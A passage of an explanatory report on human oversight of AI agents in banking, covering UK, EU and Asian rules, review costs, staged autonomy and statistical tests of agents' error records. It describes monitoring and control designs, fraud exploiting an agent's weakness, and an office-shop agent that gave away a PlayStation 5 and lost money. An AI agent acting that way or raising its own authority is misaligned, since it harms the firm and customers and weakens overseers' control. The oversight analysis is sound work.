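A British case about an ordinary computer system shows how this works. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly, in particular by not getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulator didn't have to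 show that he could have found the fault in the software.

The same reasoning would apply to the refund agent. A regulator could ask the manager much the same questions about limits, alerts and shutdown tests as an American bank examiner might. A manager who couldn't answer them would be in trouble, even if the model itself was hard to understand.

The objection is stronger where the manager did all this and the agent still harmed people. The regulator would probably have no case against the manager, and customers would depend on the bank's liability. That seems acceptable for wrong refunds and refusals, which the bank can put right if it kept good records. It is less acceptable when several firms' agents pass work to one another, because each firm's manager may have taken reasonable steps while nobody was responsible for how the agents worked together.

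Many firms already can't validate bought-in models as thoroughly as their own. If most firms know equally little about the models they buy, "reasonable" may also come to mean very little, because a manager could defend weak testing by pointing out that other firms do the same. The FCA could prevent this by setting out what a manager must do when a supplier won't provide the information needed to test a model, such as tightening the agent's limits or refusing to use it for decisions that affect customers.

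### European Union: a binding duty that starts in December 2027

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty of human oversight that applies to finance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires a bank that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own system has both duties.

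Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

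The law doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A lender could let an agent approve or refuse loans by itself if trained staff monitored it and could overrule and stop it. The law requires two people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

This flexibility keeps the law workable for systems that make thousands of decisions, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human oversight must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, given that most physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI they were using had got worse. A bank could train its staff on the bias, document the training, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

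#### Which financial uses count as high-risk

The Act names two uses specific to finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list doesn't include lending to companies, trading, monitoring for money laundering or settling card disputes. The refund agent and the treasury agent would therefore both fall outside Article 14, even though one mistake by the treasury agent could cost £10 million. The Act sorts systems mainly by their risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the American OCC's tiers also take account of money and reversibility.

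A lending system can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting an applicant's documents into folders. This exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour. An agent that estimates whether an applicant will repay would therefore still be high-risk, even if a loan officer made the final decision.

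#### The postponement, and what applies meanwhile

The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that puts a credit agent into use today would therefore come under Article 14 only if it or its supplier made such a change after 2 December 2027.

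Other EU laws already address many of the same issues. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as a refusal of credit. A firm may make such decisions only in certain circumstances, for instance when they are necessary for a contract. In that case the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

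Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily take a lender outside this rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By that logic, a loan officer who nearly always accepts an agent's score may give the bank little legal protection.

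The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers similar rights when a lender assesses them automatically. Borrowers can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers operational failures. It makes a financial firm's management body responsible for technology risk and requires the firm to test its systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave important suppliers. RTS 6 also requires trading agents to have order limits and a kill function.

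The refund agent would fall under payments law. In the EU, if a customer didn't authorise a payment, the bank generally has to return the money by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. Britain kept this deadline after leaving the EU. American banks usually have ten business days. A European or British bank that stopped its agent for five days could therefore miss the deadline on many claims unless clerks handled the unauthorised payments first. Claims about shoes that never arrived have no such deadline, because the customer did authorise the payment.

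### Singapore, Thailand and India

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The guidelines are separate from SAFR, the industry white paper on checking agents' actions. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls, including human oversight.

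The refund agent would score high on reliance, because it settles disputes without a clerk, and moderate on impact. MAS proposed to give firms 12 months to adapt once it issues the final guidelines. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. Because MAS also supervises the firms, its guidelines carry somewhat more weight than the Financial Stability Board's menu.

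The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, described earlier, is more specific, listing the credit and account approvals that call for human participation or oversight. Unlike the EU's list, which is based on the threat to people's rights, this one is based on the type of transaction, so it would probably cover the refund agent, which approves credits to customers' accounts. The Bank of Thailand issued the policy as a guideline rather than a formal notification, which it normally uses for binding requirements.

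In August 2024 the Reserve Bank of India published draft principles for the models lenders use in credit, including models from outside suppliers. The draft focuses more on testing models than on approving decisions. A lender would need a policy approved by its board, and would have to validate each model before use and at least once a year after that. The model's results would have to be consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable. These requirements would be hard to meet for a credit agent that gave different answers to the same application on different days. The refund agent doesn't assess credit, so the draft wouldn't cover it.

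A committee set up by the Reserve Bank went further in August 2025, recommending stronger governance for AI systems that act autonomously, with human oversight of medium- and high-risk uses in particular. It also said that a firm stays responsible for its AI however much it automates. These recommendations to the Reserve Bank and to firms create no duties by themselves.

None of the texts in the table below would require a clerk to approve each of the refund agent's decisions.

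| Place | Text | Who must approve or oversee what | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Financial Stability Board's sound practices | A person approves actions that meet risk-based triggers; higher-risk uses get closer oversight | No |
| United Kingdom | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | A named manager takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Yes |
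| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty | The firm monitors and answers for retail customers' outcomes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Mills Review and the FCA's October examples | Managers oversee AI and can show how they control it | No |
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people oversee high-risk systems and can override and stop them | Yes, from 2 December 2027, for new or significantly redesigned systems |
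| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation | A person steps in on request when a machine alone has made a significant decision | Yes |
| Singapore | MAS's proposed AI guidelines | Boards and senior managers oversee AI risk; human oversight rises with the risk | No, but MAS can weigh compliance |
| Thailand | Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy | A person takes part in or oversees approvals of credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers | No, it is a guideline |
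| India | Reserve Bank's draft on credit models | The board approves the policy; the lender validates each model before use and yearly | No, it is a draft |

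## What does supervision cost, and when can an agent be given more freedom?

For routine work, checking an AI agent can cost several times as much as running it. The rules described above leave a bank to decide how much checking to pay for. The bank can reasonably check fewer cases of a given kind once the agent has a long enough record with them, but no realistic record is long enough to justify this for payments that could cause a very large loss.

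### What firms report about costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable costs of an AI agent doing customer service in banking, a figure that has been widely repeated. McKinsey advises companies on adopting agents. Another 20% to 25% of variable costs goes on tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. Variable costs rise with the number of cases, so they exclude fixed costs such as cloud servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Oversight is therefore a smaller share of the total cost. The figure also may not apply to other work, since writing code, for example, uses far more tokens.

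Oversight's share of variable costs depends on token prices as well as the amount of checking, so a high share doesn't prove that a bank checks too much. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 disputes a month and uses 10p of tokens on each, or £1,000 in total. If clerks review 500 disputes at £4 each, oversight is 67% of variable costs. If they review all 10,000, it is 98%. The share would also rise if tokens became cheaper, without any extra checking.

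Automation can save money even after the cost of oversight. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of agents' runs in this kind of work. These figures are the consultancy's benchmarks and don't come from a single bank's accounts.

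Banks themselves mostly publish savings:

- BNY, a large American bank, has an agent that drafts replies to clients about payments that haven't settled, and a manager reviews each draft. Its open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026).
- First Internet Bank cut compliance reviews for government-backed small-business loans from eight to ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).
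- Yorkshire Building Society estimates that one agent saves seven minutes each time it summarises a complaint, and another saves up to 26 minutes on a complex reply. ITPro's *Yorkshire Building Society touts customer service gains with AI agents* adds that staff oversee both.

To judge whether supervision is worth its cost, a bank also needs to know how long staff spend checking and how many mistakes they find. Firms rarely publish either figure. PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) points out that few banks have even said how much money AI makes them.

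Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). If each review took 15 minutes, Stripe would need about nine full-time reviewers.

Checking still costs money when humans review less. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the work moves into permissions, logs, independent checks and repairs. Many of these costs are fixed, which favours large firms. If the refund agent's logs, alerts and tests cost £10,000 a month, a firm with 10,000 disputes a month pays £1 per dispute, while a firm with 1,000 pays £10.

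### The refund agent's costs

Suppose the bank lets the refund agent handle expensive purchases, such as furniture and holidays, and raises its £500 cap for them. Now 5% of disputes carry a possible loss above the £571 at which a review pays for itself. The possible loss averages £2,000 in these disputes and £200 in the rest. The agent still gets 1% of each group wrong, and clerks still catch 70% of errors.

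The agent makes about five errors a month on the 500 large disputes. Reviewing all 500 costs £2,000 and prevents about £7,000 of losses. The agent makes about 95 errors a month on the other 9,500 disputes, and reviewing those disputes costs £38,000 but prevents only about £13,300 of losses.

| What clerks review | Review cost per month | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £29,000 | £29,000 |
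| The 500 large disputes | £2,000 | £22,000 | £24,000 |
| All 10,000 disputes | £40,000 | £8,700 | £48,700 |

Reviewing only the large disputes is cheapest, but it leaves £22,000 of losses a month, mostly from small disputes. The bank could reduce those losses more cheaply by improving the agent, or by finding the types of small dispute it handles badly, than by reviewing more disputes.

Reviewing the large disputes pays for itself only if clerks catch at least 20% of errors. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the reviews would cost £2,000 and prevent £1,360 of losses. The losses in the table include what customers lose from wrong refusals.

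### How an agent can earn more freedom

Proposals for expanding an agent's autonomy usually start it with no power to act and relax approval as its results justify. The refund agent could go through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Decides each dispute but can't carry out the decision | Settle every dispute themselves and compare the results |
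| Approval of everything | Proposes a decision | Approve or reject all 10,000 |
| Approval by exception | Acts alone unless a trigger fires | Approve the cases that the triggers select |
| Sampling | Acts alone within its caps | Recheck a random sample afterwards |

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a similar path for software agents, from shadow running through human checkpoints to limited autonomy.

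Shadow running exposes no customer to the agent's mistakes, and it measures the clerks' error rate as well as the agent's. If the agent gets 1% of disputes wrong and the clerks independently get 2% wrong, they will disagree on about 300 of 10,000. A senior clerk can estimate both error rates by settling those 300. The method misses disputes that both get wrong, and it can't fully test how the agent gathers evidence, because only the clerk writes to the shop.

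Someone other than the agent has to judge the results. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent may request more authority but can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or raise its own limit. That evidence can come from shadow running, simulations or paper trading, in which a trading agent places pretend orders.

#### Rules for promotion and demotion

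Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent separately for each skill. The refund agent might reach the sampling stage for duplicate charges while clerks still approve every partial refund. For each batch of work, the firm calculates the correction rate:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the batch

To move up, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the firm can score quality reliably, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass that test. A person must then authorise the promotion. Software demotes the agent automatically when its correction rate gets too high or it meets cases that are too unfamiliar.

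Taken literally, the requirement to improve would block an agent that needed no corrections in either batch, because its correction rate couldn't fall any further. A firm could drop that condition once the rate is low enough. A more serious problem is that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped looking for errors. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Their small pilot, in which an AI model scored 40 to 60 answers per test, doesn't show whether agents promoted this way make fewer mistakes.

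Careless approval can also give an agent more freedom without anyone deciding to. Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, and his colleagues would classify an agent by its approval logs rather than its settings. If clerks approve nearly everything without thought, the agent is in practice acting alone, with a person as a fallback, and the bank should assess it that way.

Before relaxing approval requirements, a bank can test the reviewers as well as the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers to predict which records an action will affect, explain how to undo it and find the evidence behind it before they see the answers. Clerks who can't do this for a partial refund are unlikely to step in usefully once the agent handles partial refunds alone.

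### How many clean cases are enough?

The 3/n rule of thumb used earlier comes from the chance that an agent handles n cases without an error. If its true error rate is p, and errors are independent, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent handles 3,000 cases without an error, a bank can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% or more would do this at most one time in 20.

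This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d, the formula becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

With a 70% catch rate, the bank needs about 4,300 cases. Reviewing that many costs about £17,000, and the refund agent takes 13 days to handle them. A bank with 300 disputes a month would need more than 14 months to reach that number.

Insisting on a perfect record would reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05% makes about two mistakes in 4,300 cases, and clerks would find at least one of them nearly four times out of five. The bank can allow a few errors if it reviews more cases:

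| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% if reviewers catch every error | Cases needed if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 11,100 |

The bank has to choose the row in advance. If it keeps extending the test until the agent passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

An error rate of 0.1% is also stricter than some cases need. By the break-even rule, a review isn't worth its cost c when p × d × L is less than c, where L is the loss from an error. Combining this with the formula for p gives the number of clean cases needed before the bank can drop the review:

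n = 3 × L ÷ c

For disputes with a £200 loss and a £4 review, this is 150 cases. For £2,000 disputes it is 1,500, or three months' worth. The clerks' catch rate doesn't change these numbers, because inattentive clerks miss more errors during the test but would also prevent fewer losses if the bank kept them. A clean record therefore shows that the reviews aren't worth their cost, but the reason may be that the clerks miss errors rather than that the agent makes few. The bank could find out by planting errors and checking how many the clerks catch.

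#### Why a clean record can't rule out a disaster

The treasury agent that sends £10 million payments would need millions of clean cases, and a shorter record can be misleading. Suppose each payment has a one-in-50,000 chance of going to the wrong account, and the bank can't recover the money if it does. The average loss is then £200 per payment, 50 times the cost of a review. Yet the agent has about a 92% chance of handling 4,300 payments without sending one to the wrong account.

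A record of mostly small cases is also weak evidence about large ones. If only 215 of 4,300 clean refund disputes were large, the error rate on large disputes could still be about 2%. At that rate, a £4 review of a £2,000 dispute prevents about £28 of losses on average, so the clerks should keep reviewing large disputes.

The calculation also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A fraudster who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, and months of claims from honest customers don't show how the agent would respond to fraud.

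#### Why the record weakens when something changes

The formula also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. McKinsey finds that deployed agents often need adjusting every couple of days. If every adjustment reset the count of cases, the refund agent would never reach 4,300.

Hsu and colleagues deal with this by sorting changes into those that cancel the old evidence, those that require some retesting and those that have no effect. A new kind of work, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important control would normally cancel the old evidence, as would a model change that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter template should not cancel it.

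The bank could release small adjustments together once a month. It could also run the old and new versions on the same past disputes and have clerks check only those where the decisions differ. If the decisions differ on 40 of 5,000 disputes, checking those at £4 each costs £160, instead of £20,000 for the full set. This shows whether the change made decisions better or worse, but not how the new version gathers fresh evidence. To check that, the bank could return the agent to full approval for a few days. *Soei* (2026) similarly proposes demoting a coding agent automatically if a model upgrade pushes its results past a set limit.

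Good results may not carry over to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that ran Anthropic's office shop. After Anthropic improved it, the agent did much better in the company's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Similarly, a refund agent that works well with a bank's long-standing customers could struggle if the bank buys another lender with different customers and shops.

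### How much autonomy should agents have?

Some people want a person to approve every consequential action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues for a version of this, in which certain types of action always need approval, however good the agent's record. It also recommends keeping most other consequential actions below full autonomy for now, because the evidence is thin and applies only to the particular action tested. The arithmetic for the treasury agent supports a permanent approval requirement for that agent's actions, but it is much weaker support for requiring approval of £60 refunds.

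Others would rely mainly on hard limits and monitoring. The Global Financial Markets Association asked the Financial Stability Board to avoid wording that could require human oversight in all circumstances. For lower-risk work, it prefers automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent tests to manual reviews that add little. Its members would save money under such a policy, but Hsu and colleagues, writing from a different position, make the related argument that an agent acting without approval can be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, provided that software blocks actions outside its limits and the agent has a tested way to stop safely.

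Plans to use large numbers of agents push firms in this direction. McKinsey expects one employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents, according to Banking Dive. If each agent made as many decisions as the refund agent, that employee would be responsible for 6,600 to 9,900 decisions a day. Rechecking 5% of them in an eight-hour day would leave about 1 to 1.5 minutes per case.

A third view is that firms should wait for more reliable agents before letting them act alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. When an agent pays refunds by itself, no one reviews them first. On this view, a bank could use agents to gather evidence and draft decisions in the meantime.

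#### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that a bank could measure. One is how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, since approval adds little protection if they catch few. Another is what kinds of errors the agent makes. Payment caps are a strong safeguard if most errors are overpayments, but they do nothing about wrong refusals.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly agents become dependable. The best score on the simulated bank test doubled in nine months, so a short wait could bring a much better agent. But that improvement is weak evidence that errors on the bank's own cases will fall from 1% to 0.1%. Shadow running lets a bank keep measuring new agents while it waits.

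People also make different assumptions about how often staff get the same work wrong. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026) reports that its customer-service agent scored 98% on quality checks, beating a large European bank's staff. This is weak evidence, because Gradient Labs sells the agent and a quality score isn't an error rate. If clerks working by hand get 2% of disputes wrong, they make 200 errors a month, twice as many as the refund agent acting alone. At 0.2%, they make 20, fewer than the 30 that remain when clerks review everything the agent does.

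Waiting to use the agent also costs money. A clerk who reviews 50 disputes a day at £4 each costs the bank £200 a day. If the same clerk can settle 30 disputes a day by hand, each costs about £6.67, or roughly £67,000 a month for all 10,000. Even if clerks make only 20 errors a month, at an average loss of £290, the total rises to about £72,500. The comparable total was £24,000 when the agent settled disputes and clerks reviewed only the large ones. The bank could therefore spend up to about £48,500 a month on running and monitoring the agent before settling disputes by hand became cheaper.

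That gap won't exist everywhere. McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* suggests that moderate adoption could cut banks' costs by 15% to 20%, but Bain's *how token economics will change opex* finds that agents already cost more than offshore staff in a few areas. Token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, according to McKinsey research reported in Reuters' *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (2026). Customers can also lose from waiting, for example when a refund takes a week instead of an hour.

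People who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether a bank should let software refuse a customer's claim without human review. Customers seem to favor giving agents some freedom, within limits. In a McKinsey survey of 46,000 retail banking customers, reported by Reuters, 72% of those who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve alone at $500.
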